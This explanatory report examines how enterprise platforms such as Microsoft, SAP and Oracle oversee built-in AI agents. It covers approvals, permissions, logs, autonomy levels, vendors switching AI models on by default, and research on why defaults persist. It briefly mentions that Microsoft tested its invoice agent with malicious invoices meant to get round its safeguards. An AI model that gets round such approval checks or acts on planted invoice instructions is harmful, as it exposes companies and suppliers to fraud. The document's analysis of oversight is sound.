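# Enterprise software platforms as chokepoints for overseeing AI agents

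## What are AI agents in enterprise software, and what does overseeing them involve?

Enterprise platforms are the software suites in which companies keep their records and do their daily work. Most large companies buy them from a few vendors, including Microsoft, SAP, Salesforce, Oracle, ServiceNow and Workday. Some suites, such as Microsoft 365, cover email, documents and meetings. Others are ERP (enterprise resource planning) systems, which keep a company's finance, purchasing, stock and staff records in one shared database, so when a warehouse clerk books in a delivery, the accounts department can see it. In the cloud versions, the vendor runs the software and gives each customer a separate space on it, called a tenant. An administrator employed by the customer decides who can see and change what within the tenant.

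The vendors are now building AI agents into these suites. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal in several steps and acts through tools, for example by changing records or sending messages. In April, Oracle (2026) announced twelve applications for finance and supply chain work that can "make and execute decisions" inside a business process and pass exceptions to people. Somebody has to oversee these agents, but it is hard to say who, because several parties each hold some of the controls.

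Companies seldom leave an enterprise platform because so much of how they operate is built into it. TechTarget's *Inside the push to turn AI agents into suite functionality* describes how the "system of record" contains a company's permissions, workflows, compliance rules and business logic as well as its data. A company that switches has to rebuild all of that elsewhere while still paying staff and suppliers. Oracle counts 11,000 organisations on its main cloud ERP product alone. For most of them, the most readily available agent is the one that comes with the software they already have, and Oracle charges no extra subscription for its invoice agent.

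### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from a rule

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents, 13 of them on enterprise platforms. To be included, a system had to work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in the world through tools, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer. An ordinary chatbot does not qualify because it only produces text. An agent with write access can cause harm directly, while a chatbot's text usually causes harm only when a person acts on it.

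Companies have automated office work for decades, mostly with rules written in advance, such as one that sends any invoice over €10,000 to the finance director. An auditor can read such a rule and know what it will do before it runs. Microsoft's Payables Agent, which processes suppliers' invoices in the company's Business Central ERP, instead starts from general instructions in ordinary language, reads the captions and tooltips on each screen, and uses them to choose its next click or entry. If the system rejects an entry, the agent can process the error message and try another. Its steps "aren't hardcoded", according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*. This makes the agent adaptable, but an auditor can't read its steps in advance. Overseeing it therefore involves limiting what it may access or change, watching it work and checking the result.

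Existing permissions and approval workflows still apply to the agent, and they provide much of the protection in the following example.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails a PDF invoice with a note that its bank account has changed. Before the money goes out, a person or a piece of software has to read the invoice, match it to an order, update the bank details and schedule the payment.

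The Payables Agent first monitors a mailbox, extracts the amounts and line items from each PDF, and looks for the supplier in the company's records by tax number, name or address. To allow this, an administrator activates the agent and assigns it permissions that it cannot exceed. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent has its own user identity, so the records distinguish its entries from those made by people. An employee whom Microsoft calls the agent supervisor can follow its progress in a side panel and stop a task midway, and the administrator can switch the agent off for the whole company. Mistakes do little harm at this stage because the agent has produced only a draft. If it finds no matching supplier, it stops and prompts the supervisor, who may tell it to create a new supplier record. That record stays blocked until a person releases it, and Microsoft gives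 the agent no function for approving suppliers.

Matching means comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. Microsoft scheduled a feature for public preview in January 2026 that finds the order even when the invoice has no order number. A wrong match could lead the company to pay for goods that never arrived. The supervisor sees the draft, with a note on the agent's reasoning beside each field that needs review, and can correct it. A person must approve the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, and after that nobody can edit the draft. Oracle, by contrast, gives part of the oversight to another of its own agents. In an Oracle demonstration, one agent captures the invoice data and a second checks for duplicates, odd amounts, mismatched currencies and wrong taxes before the invoice goes to a person for approval.

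Changes to a supplier's bank details are especially risky because a criminal can pose as the supplier and ask for future payments to go to a new account. This common fraud, which the US bank PNC calls vendor impersonation, is a form of business email compromise. Business email compromise cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, and a survey by AFP, an association of finance professionals, found that it affected 74% of organisations that year. Microsoft does not list changing a known supplier's bank details among the Payables Agent's jobs, but an administrator could in principle give an agent permission to edit those records. The organisation would then need a way to catch false account numbers.

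The standard safeguard is to require a second person's approval. Accountants call the principle segregation of duties, meaning that no one person may carry out all steps of a sensitive transaction. On SAP's system, the customer marks certain fields as sensitive. If one of those fields changes, SAP keeps the supplier out of the payment run until a second authorised person confirms the change. SAP never allows the person who made the change to confirm it. Microsoft offers a similar check in its finance and operations apps, a separate ERP line. According to Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow* ("vendor" means supplier), the customer has to turn the feature on, pick the fields that need approval, and decide how to treat changes that arrive by data import. One import option lets changes through without approval.

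So the administrator decides whether this check exists, and even when it does, SAP blocks only the automatic payment run, not manual payments. An agent can also weaken the check. If an employee tells an agent to edit the record under the agent's own user identity, and the same employee then confirms the change, the system registers two users although only one person has reviewed it.

The next step is payment. The agent described in Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* schedules and submits payment runs. Oracle requires a user to confirm before any action and keeps the agent within the customer's existing approvals and segregation of duties, so this protection is only as good as those controls. SAP's *Invoicing Assistant*, by contrast, advertises "touchless" processing with minimal human involvement, from receiving the invoice to scheduling payment.

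Staff can pull a payment until the payment file reaches the bank. After that, nobody inside the platform can undo it, and the company has to ask its bank for a recall. The FBI runs a process for freezing stolen transfers, and in 2025 it froze about $507 million (61%) of the $833 million lost in 3,574 domestic cases, according to IC3, though frozen money has not yet been returned. A draft can be deleted without loss, and most errors in it are still easy to fix, so an approval is much more useful before bank details are changed or the payment run starts than at the draft stage.

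### Four parties, six tasks

The invoice agent involves four parties. A model developer, such as OpenAI, trains the language model. The platform vendor connects the model to tools and company records and sells the result as a feature. The customer's administrator configures it. An employee works alongside it and approves what it proposes. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does when it runs its enterprise agents on its own models, but most agents in the Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

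Oversight itself comes down to six tasks. Each party can do some part of most of them:

| Task | Model developer | Platform vendor | Administrator | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the model | Tests the agent on sample cases | Can test it on the company's own data | Reports errors |
| Setting permissions | Sets terms of use for the model | Fixes what the agent can never do | Chooses what it may read and change | Chooses what work to hand it |
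| Approving actions | None | Decides which actions must wait for approval | Decides who approves, and can add approvals | Approves or rejects |
| Keeping logs | Sees little of the customer's records | Builds the logs | Reviews them | Sees the agent's steps |
| Stopping | Can withdraw the model | Can withdraw the feature everywhere | Can disable it for the company | Can stop one task |
| Answering for harm | To the vendor, by contract | To the customer, by contract | To the employer | To the employer |

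The division is less clear-cut than the table suggests. For example, Microsoft tested the Payables Agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios, compared its work with that of human reviewers, and fed it malicious invoices meant to get round its safeguards. But Microsoft could not test it with every customer's suppliers and chart of accounts, which the agent uses to suggest how to book an invoice. The customer has those records but cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split at HubSpot, a maker of sales and marketing software whose agents run only on OpenAI's models. In their account, the vendor cannot foresee every use, the customer cannot inspect the model, and the working agent is a joint product of both. Most vendors also publish little about their safety tests, so customers often cannot tell what they still need to check.

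Logs have a similar gap. Microsoft stores the Payables Agent's prompts and responses for 20 days to help with support requests, while the agent's entries stay in the books under its name. An auditor who asks in April about an odd booking in January may find the entry and the user identity, but not the prompts behind it.

The contracts assign liability for harm only among the parties who signed them. A supplier whose payment went to a criminal has no contract with the model developer, so it will turn to the customer. How far the law shifts that responsibility to anyone else is a separate question.

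### How much the agent does alone

The amount of oversight left to the employee depends on how much autonomy the agent has. The Index uses a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's makers designed it to run without the user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
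2. Collaborator: user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it cannot go on alone or needs a signature for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

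Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, also adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

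Staufer and colleagues found that people set up enterprise agents at the lower levels of the scale, choosing triggers and limits on a screen, but that the agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. A new email or a changed record sets them off, and at six of the companies in the Index no human takes part while the task runs. The Payables Agent is at about level 4, since a person must approve the consequential steps. That may change, because Microsoft wrote in the preview documentation that certain steps in the process would eventually become optional, depending on how the customer configures the agent. Oracle described a similar direction in the notes to an earlier release of its Payments Agent, where it wrote of turning payables staff from "operational specialist" into "governors" who manage by exception.

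At Level 4, a person who approves a hundred correct drafts in a row may stop reading them. This rubber-stamping is a well-known weakness, and Feng and colleagues list it among the level's open problems. Careful review also takes staff time, which the customer hoped to save. It therefore seems optimistic to count an approval button as oversight without asking how many approvals each employee handles a day and what information they have when they press it.

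### Where a control sits

A vendor-level control is a safeguard that the vendor builds in or sets for all its customers. In the invoice example, the block on any new supplier that the Payables Agent creates is a vendor-level control, so it applies even in a ten-person firm whose owner has never opened the settings. A customer-level control is a safeguard that each customer must choose, configure or buy, such as the second approval for changed bank details.

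The difference matters because many companies share a platform. A chokepoint is a place that most of an activity passes through, so a rule applied there reaches most of it. If Oracle changes what its Payments Agent may do without confirmation, a software update can carry that change, good or bad, to thousands of finance departments. Model developers are also a chokepoint, one layer down, but to them an instruction to edit a supplier record looks much the same whether or not the new account number is genuine. The software vendor knows which field is a bank account and which user is asking, and the customer knows, or can find out by phone, whether the supplier really changed its account.

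For each of the six tasks, the party that can do it may differ from the party that does it. Microsoft, for example, has built a second approval for changed bank details into its finance and operations apps. It has the technical ability to require this approval for every customer, but currently each customer has to find the setting and turn it on.

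## How do agents get switched on by default?

Unlike the second approval for changed bank details, several of Microsoft's recent AI features were turned on for most customers that did not opt out in time. The steps are usually the same. Microsoft posts a notice in the Message Center, a feed for administrators, and adds a setting to the page where they manage Copilot, its AI assistant for Microsoft 365. Administrators have a few weeks to change the setting before the feature goes live in every eligible tenant whose administrator has not made a choice.

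GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where companies store and review their code, follows a similar routine. Microsoft and GitHub both publish dated notices, so outsiders can check much of what happened and when. These examples come from one corporate group and may not reflect what SAP, Salesforce, Oracle, ServiceNow and Workday do. Practice varies even within Microsoft, where the Payables Agent stays off until an administrator activates it.

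### Available, visible or acting

"On by default" can mean three things, and the risks differ a good deal.

A feature is available when the tenant's settings let people use it. When Microsoft made Anthropic's Claude models available in Copilot, very little changed in tenants where nobody selected them. According to Microsoft, people building agents in Copilot Studio had to select the model for each agent, and users of Researcher, an agent that compiles reports, had to select "Try Claude".

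From the end of January 2027, Microsoft plans to show Cowork, Code and Autopilot, three Copilot features that it bills by use, to everyone with a Copilot licence, whether or not they are allowed to run them yet. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, a monthly guide for administrators, advises them to decide beforehand how to handle requests for access. Administrators who would rather wait may have to explain the delay to colleagues who can already see the features.

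An event can trigger an agent without a user's request, as an incoming invoice triggers the Payables Agent. As far as the notices show, none of the default changes Microsoft and GitHub made in 2026 started such an agent by itself. The changes made models and tools available for agents to use.

It isn't always clear whether a default setting only makes an agent available or also puts it to work. In Excel and PowerPoint, one setting lets Copilot use Claude by default when it writes or revises content, so an employee who asks for a new slide may send company text to Anthropic's model without anyone at the company having decided that Anthropic would process it.

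### Claude in Copilot, January 2026

In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Claude in some parts of Copilot as an alternative to OpenAI's models. An administrator had to opt in, and the customer had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, a commentary by a Microsoft 365 administrator, this worried people because Microsoft's customer agreements and its commitments on audits and where data stays did not cover the use of Claude.

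On 8 December 2025, Microsoft announced a different arrangement in a notice that the IT company itelio has reproduced as *Coming Soon*. Anthropic had become a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contracts. Claude would be on by default for most commercial customers from 7 January 2026. The new setting was due to appear on the day of the notice, already switched on, which gave administrators 30 days to opt out before the default took effect.

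The planned period was reasonable, but the dates were not firm. Office 365 IT Pros reported that the setting had still not appeared after 8 December in a European tenant, though Claude was going to stay off there anyway. Activation also slipped. Microsoft expected to reach all eligible customers only by the end of February, and on 2 February it was still completing checks before a full release in Researcher. Microsoft also releases Copilot features to some users within a tenant before others, so an administrator who saw no Claude on 7 January could easily have been wrong to conclude that the company had been left out.

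Only a global administrator could opt out, and Microsoft warned that some features might stop working as a result. The setting applied to the whole tenant, so a company that wanted twenty people to try Claude had to allow it for everyone or no one. Microsoft planned to let administrators enable outside models for particular users or groups from late April 2026.

Microsoft left the setting off by default in the EU, the UK and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Office 365 IT Pros thought this was the likely reason for the exception. European customers that had already opted in under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again because the contract had changed. Elsewhere, Microsoft stopped requiring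 customers to opt in when the contract changed.

### What took effect in Europe in May

A few months later, Microsoft announced a narrower default for the same regions. According to the notice, preserved as itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a new setting would allow Claude in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May 2026 and in Word from the summer, unless an administrator changed it. Data would leave the EU Data Boundary for processing, but not for storage. The notice exempted only tenants that already had the general Claude setting on, so, as worded, the new default also applied to companies that had explicitly declined Claude in that setting.

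It is hard to establish whether all of this happened. Microsoft did withdraw an Anthropic setting on 1 May, but its documentation identifies this as the "independent processor" setting. That appears to be the old opt-in under Anthropic's own terms, so withdrawing it did not cancel the new default. According to the same documentation, the setting for Excel and PowerPoint is on by default in European and UK tenants created after 25 March 2026. Microsoft refers administrators of older tenants to their own Message Center.

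Other notices describe different defaults. On 30 April Microsoft (2026) announced Claude for editing Word documents and described it as off in the EU, EFTA and the UK until an administrator enabled it. A notice on the separate Copilot Chat feature, updated on 12 May and copied in itelio's *Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, also listed Claude as off in those regions. In the notice about Excel and PowerPoint, the default depended on how much capacity Anthropic had available, so older tenants may well have ended up with different settings. The new default clearly applied to new tenants. Microsoft announced it for older tenants too, but the later documentation does not confirm it, so an administrator would have to check the settings page.

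### From "off" to "on" in December

On 5 November 2026 Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced that Claude's processing would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) wrote that the setting was disabled by default in the EU and EFTA and that administrators could turn it on at any time. A customer who read only this would have concluded that the setting would stay off unless an administrator turned it on.

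That was out of date within days. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported on 14 November that Microsoft would enable Claude on 9 December in every EU and EFTA tenant that had made no selection. Tenants that had explicitly refused, or had selected particular users or groups, would keep their settings.

The European consultancy site schneider.im noted that neither option on the settings page was selected in the original "off" state. Administrators who were content with "off" had no reason to change anything, so they recorded no refusal. Microsoft treated the lack of a selection as "off" in January but will treat it as "on" in December, so these administrators must now select "No users" to keep it off.

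Microsoft is also retiring the option that limited Claude to the Microsoft 365 apps. Tenants with that setting will also move to "All users" unless someone chooses another setting, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). For some companies this overrides a deliberate limit. Others may have had the limited setting only because Microsoft switched it on in May, and they could go from no Claude, to Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, to Claude across Copilot within eight months without anyone on staff making a decision.

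Microsoft can at least argue that the main obstacle has gone for the EU and EFTA, but that argument is much weaker for the UK, where the default changes on the same day. Drawing on coverage in The Register, Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that the EU Data Boundary does not cover the UK and that Anthropic processes the data in the US. ChangePilot adds that Microsoft has not committed to processing the data in the UK. The May setting had also allowed processing outside the boundary by default. Where the data goes clearly explains only part of Microsoft's regional policy.

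### How much notice customers get

The shortest notice period came in July 2026, when Microsoft gave Copilot access to models that OpenAI operates itself, beginning with GPT-5.6, so that customers could get new models sooner. Copilot already used OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on its own Azure cloud. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) states that the setting for these new models was "initially disabled by default" on 9 July and would turn on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers unless an administrator chose "No users". "Disabled by default" is a stretch for a setting that turns on automatically after fifteen days. Choosing "No users" blocked only the models running on OpenAI's infrastructure and left those on Azure in place.

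| Change | Notice | Activation | Days | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Copilot, most regions | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 | Disable Anthropic as a subprocessor |
| OpenAI-operated models in Copilot | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 | Select "No users" |
| New models in GitHub Copilot | 29 July 2026 | From 26 August 2026 | 28 | Disable the default policy, or individual models |
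| Unconfigured features in GitHub Copilot | 24 September 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 28 | Disable the default policy, or individual features |
| Claude in Copilot, UK | By 11 November 2026 | 9 December 2026 | At least 28 | Select "No users" |

Four weeks is probably enough for a company with someone whose job includes reading these notices. Two weeks in July is tight even for such a company if legal or security staff have to approve a new firm handling its data. In a small firm where the administrator is also the office manager, the length of the notice period may hardly matter, because nobody opens the Message Center.

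### GitHub reverses the meaning of "unconfigured"

GitHub Copilot suggests, writes and reviews code, and some of its features are agents. A large customer has an enterprise account containing several organisations, often one per department or subsidiary. Administrators can set policies at either level, or leave them unconfigured.

In November 2025, GitHub fixed an error that had let organisations enable features their enterprise had not yet made a decision about. From then on, an unconfigured enterprise policy meant "Disabled" for the organisations below it. GitHub explained that features should stay restricted until the enterprise administrator enabled or delegated them. It left on the features that organisations had already enabled through the error, to avoid disrupting their work.

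The same month, GitHub gave administrators their first policy for agent mode, in which Copilot works through a coding task in several steps inside the programmer's editor. Agent mode had been on for all users until then, so GitHub set the new policy to "Enabled" by default, again to prevent disruption. The reason is understandable, but setting defaults this way gives vendors an incentive to release a feature before its control. Programmers were already using agent mode by the time their administrators could refuse it.

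GitHub used to require administrators to turn on each new model by hand. In late July 2026, it announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* that models an administrator had not configured would follow a new default policy, which was set to enabled. Administrators had 28 days to review the policy in their settings before GitHub began enforcing it gradually on 26 August. Models they had explicitly enabled or disabled kept their settings. Administrators can reverse the default later, which changes every model that follows it at once.

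GitHub turned to features next, in a notice published on 24 September and summarised in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, by the consultancy Convective. From 22 October, finished features that administrators had left unconfigured would come on, along with code review and access to MCP servers. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server connects an AI system to tools and data elsewhere, so this policy affects what an agent can do far more than a new model does. Convective calls it the setting with the most reach and would never leave it to a default. Convective sells help with such settings, but the advice is sound. Enabling the policy does not connect any particular server, but it removes a point at which an administrator would otherwise have had to give approval.

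In under a year, "unconfigured" went from meaning off to meaning on. The meaning of an explicit choice can change too. In July 2025, GitHub redefined "Enabled" for GitHub Models, a separate feature. Instead of letting each organisation choose to turn the feature on, the setting now turned it on everywhere and stopped organisations from turning it off (GitHub, 2025).

Vendors can also change what a setting covers. GitHub (2026) announced in August that its cloud agent and two chat products would move to a single policy, which may make it harder for a company to allow the chat products without also allowing the agent.

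### What stays off

Both companies exclude some models and customers from their defaults. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 remain off in Microsoft 365 in every region, including those where other Claude models are on. Anthropic stores data from these models, mostly for up to 30 days according to Constantin, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover that stored data. GitHub leaves Fable 5 off for a similar reason. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* also excludes unfinished models and open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained model for anyone to run. GitHub does not override an enterprise's decision to permit only models that keep data in a given region or meet US government security rules. When Microsoft introduced the January default, its government clouds had no Claude setting because Claude lacked certification under FedRAMP, the US government's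 security programme for cloud services.

Most of these exclusions concern who holds the data, for how long, and under whose terms, and not so much what an agent can do. GitHub's default excludes a model whose maker retains data but allows connectors through which an agent can reach other systems. Excluding unfinished features does limit what may go wrong, but a finished feature can still be powerful. The defaults are fairly careful about confidentiality but offer less protection against an agent changing the wrong record.

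Microsoft does sometimes impose a safeguard on every customer. It gives each new agent built in Copilot Studio its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users. This identity is much like the Payables Agent's, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that customers cannot opt out.

### Why vendors default to "on"

Microsoft's stated reason for enabling Claude by default was its "commitment to offering choice between leading AI models". This is not a strong argument for a default, because administrators have the same choice of models whether they have to turn Claude on or turn it off. The default changes which models employees can use in companies where the administrator does nothing.

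GitHub has a better reason: it wants customers to get new models without an administrator stepping in each time. Models now change so fast that enabling each one by hand is a real burden. GitHub is retiring ten Copilot models between 16 November and 18 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. The replacements come on by default, but administrators who refused the default have to enable them by hand or risk leaving programmers without a model they rely on. A cautious company's staff must repeat this work every time the list of models changes.

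Vendors also have a commercial interest in getting customers to use their products. Microsoft publishes a guide to ten recommended Copilot settings, which it presents as ways to "improve adoption, satisfaction, and retention". Given this interest, nobody should assume that a vendor chose a default because it was the safest setting. But this doesn't show that the defaults are bad for customers, many of whom bought Copilot so that their staff would use it.

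GitHub wrote in *Global model policy generally available* that it was considering requiring administrators to make an explicit choice instead of inferring one. This would fix the worst feature of the European change, in which Microsoft treats a customer's silence first as refusal and later as agreement. But GitHub would still need a rule for customers who never answer, and if it kept giving them new models in the meantime, little would change. Keeping features off until customers answer would give the vendor a reason to make sure someone reads the question.

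The notices from Microsoft and GitHub do not give the number of customers in any region that refused any of these changes. Microsoft could probably work this out for Claude in Copilot. For most of 2026, the general setting was on in the US and off in Europe, so Microsoft could compare how many tenants in each place changed it. European companies had another reason to leave it off, because their data would have left the EU Data Boundary, so the difference between the regions would overstate the effect of the default. The comparison would still be better evidence than either company has given its customers so far.

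## How often do people and organisations change a default?

Without figures from vendors on how often customers change defaults, the best evidence comes from other decisions, mostly individuals' choices about pensions, insurance or search engines. Economists and psychologists have studied these for decades and generally find that many people keep whatever option someone else selected for them, but they disagree about how many and why. The reasons affect how likely we should expect an administrator who manages hundreds of settings to be to change a default.

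### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why people keep a default: changing it takes effort, they read it as advice, and they tend to treat it as something they already have.

Keeping a default takes no work, but before an administrator changes one, someone has to find out what the feature does, who relies on it and whether the company's lawyers object. This work grows with the number of settings. MySQL, a widely used database program, has more than 600 options, according to *The Same Only Different* (2025), a paper on software configuration. If effort is what stops people from changing defaults, administrators will leave almost every setting as they found it, whether the vendor chose "on" or "off", and will mainly change the ones that have already caused trouble.

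People also take a default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knew more than they do. But Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who doubted the intentions behind them. An administrator who regards the vendor as the expert on its own software would keep most of its defaults but look harder at those that plainly help the vendor's sales, so refusals would cluster on those features.

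Finally, people judge their options against what they have now, and they usually mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. This makes the notice period unusually important. Before a new feature goes live, "off" is the status quo, so an administrator who reads the notice is somewhat inclined to refuse. Once employees use the feature, switching it off takes something away from them. If this is the main reason defaults persist, most refusals should come in the first few weeks, and a short notice period would have a disproportionate effect in keeping a feature on.

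A default's influence also depends on how much time people have to decide. In four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, White et al. (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and that the effect was trivial or absent when they had longer. An administrator working through a long page of settings is in much the same position as the hurried participants. But if the legal department has already flagged one of those settings, the administrator may spend a week on it, and the default may then have very little influence.

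### Pensions and the average default

*The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, is the best-known study of defaults. It examined a large US company that had changed how employees joined its 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new employees unless they refused, paid 3% of their salary into the plan and put the money in a low-risk fund. By mid-1999, 86% of employees hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to join.

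Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default 3% saving rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. So the company's default got people into the plan but also kept many of them saving at a low rate. Similarly, when a vendor turns on an agent, a customer who is happy to have it may also keep whatever permissions and approval rules come with it.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, each comparing an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. The average effect (Cohen's d) was 0.68, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far individuals typically are from the average. In the datasets on yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its share by about 27 percentage points, so an option that 40% of people would pick when it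 isn't the default might be picked by 67% when it is.

The results varied widely around this average. Forty-six were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. About 2% of the variation came from sampling chance and the rest from differences between the studies. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold environmental preferences more strongly. If so, defaults should be powerful for most software settings, since few administrators have strong feelings about them. They should be weaker where a company already has a firm policy, for example on which countries its data may go to.

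To test the three causes, two trained raters scored how likely each study's design was to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies where the raters saw more implied advice. Effects were also larger where the default looked more like the existing state of affairs, but this second result weakened under a different statistical method. The effort needed to change the default made no measurable difference.

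The experiments hardly varied the effort needed to change a default, so they don't show that effort is unimportant. Governments and companies do vary it. Jachimowicz and colleagues give the example of Chile, which once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled 184 results and grouped interventions by the mental process they worked on. Those that made a choice easier or harder had the largest average effect (d = 0.52). Microsoft's rule that only a global administrator could refuse Claude is a mild obstacle of this kind in companies where someone else manages Copilot.

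### The dispute over publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so a pooled average can be too high. In 2022 this problem led to a public argument about research on nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues had pooled 447 results from 212 publications and reported an average effect size (d) of 0.43.

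*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data. It combined several models of how unpublished studies might distort the record, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect was again indistinguishable from zero after correction.

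The evidence for defaults is stronger than for nudges in general. Mertens and colleagues put defaults in a group called "decision structure", as *How well do nudges work?* explains, and this group had the largest average effect before correction. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced that effect from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Both estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range from zero to more than 0.4, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they relied on a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, who checked for publication bias with simpler methods that can mislead when results vary so much.

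Other critics objected to the averages themselves. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked at the largest and smallest effects in two categories and found studies with almost nothing in common. The largest "nudge" for food choices was a canteen serving bigger portions of pasta, and people ate more of it. They also noted that the corrected effect for financial nudges was zero with no variation, which would mean that no default had ever changed a financial decision. That is very hard to reconcile with what Madrian and Shea found. They think researchers may even publish too few studies of defaults, because everyone already expects defaults to work.

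Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the criticism further. The corrections assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of the true effects must be negative. Yet 91% of the estimates in the data are positive, so researchers must have left most of the negative results unpublished. A lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do little and a few do a lot, fits the data equally well. This is a good objection, but the page's alternative figure of 0.26 is less useful. It is the average of only the positive effects in Maier and colleagues' model, which had a spread of about 0.3. A bell curve with that spread and a centre of exactly zero would give about 0.24 by the same method, so the figure mainly reflects how much the effects of nudges vary.

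The dispute mostly affects which number to quote for the effect of a vendor's default. The 27-point average may well be too high, and it isn't a reliable estimate for a particular setting in Copilot or SAP. But correcting the average would not be nearly enough to explain away a change as large as the one in the pension plan.

### What remains after a few years

Most studies of defaults measure a choice soon after people make it. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed automatic enrolment in nine 401(k) plans for longer. Employees often left before they were fully entitled to their employer's matching contributions, and many withdrew a large part of their savings when they left. Some of the plans also used auto-escalation, which raises an employee's contribution rate every year by default. Only 40% of employees with this default accepted the first increase.

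With all this counted, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and auto-escalation raised it by another 0.3%. At firms that adopted both, the saving gap between employees hired before and after the change shrank from 3.5% of income to 0.8%, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*. These gains are far smaller than a jump from 49% to 86% would suggest. US law now requires most plans set up after 2022 to enrol new employees automatically, as NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* notes.

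A default can change what people have without changing much of what they do, so the number of tenants with an agent switched on would greatly overstate how many employees use it. People also seem to notice a default when it costs them more. An administrator is probably more likely to question an agent that adds to the monthly bill than one that gains access to another set of records at no charge, although the second may be riskier.

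### Preference, inattention and lack of experience

A vendor can reasonably say that a customer who leaves an agent on may want it, and counting unchanged settings can't show whether that's true. A recent experiment on search engines comes closer because it separated people who preferred the default from those who had forgotten about it and those who had never tried anything else.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 desktop internet users through an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 96% of them used Google for most of these before the experiment. The researchers then assigned them at random to a control group, where nothing changed, or to one of three treatments:

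| Treatment | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through setting it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered most of them $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% of those offered $10 switched, and 33% of these kept Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted. Bing's share among them was 66% after one week and 46% after two months |

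The tiny effect of active choice suggests that most Google users stayed because they preferred Google, or thought they did. But after two weeks with Bing, a third of the users who had accepted payment to switch chose to keep using it. They had known little about Bing before, and most of them reported that it was better than they had expected.

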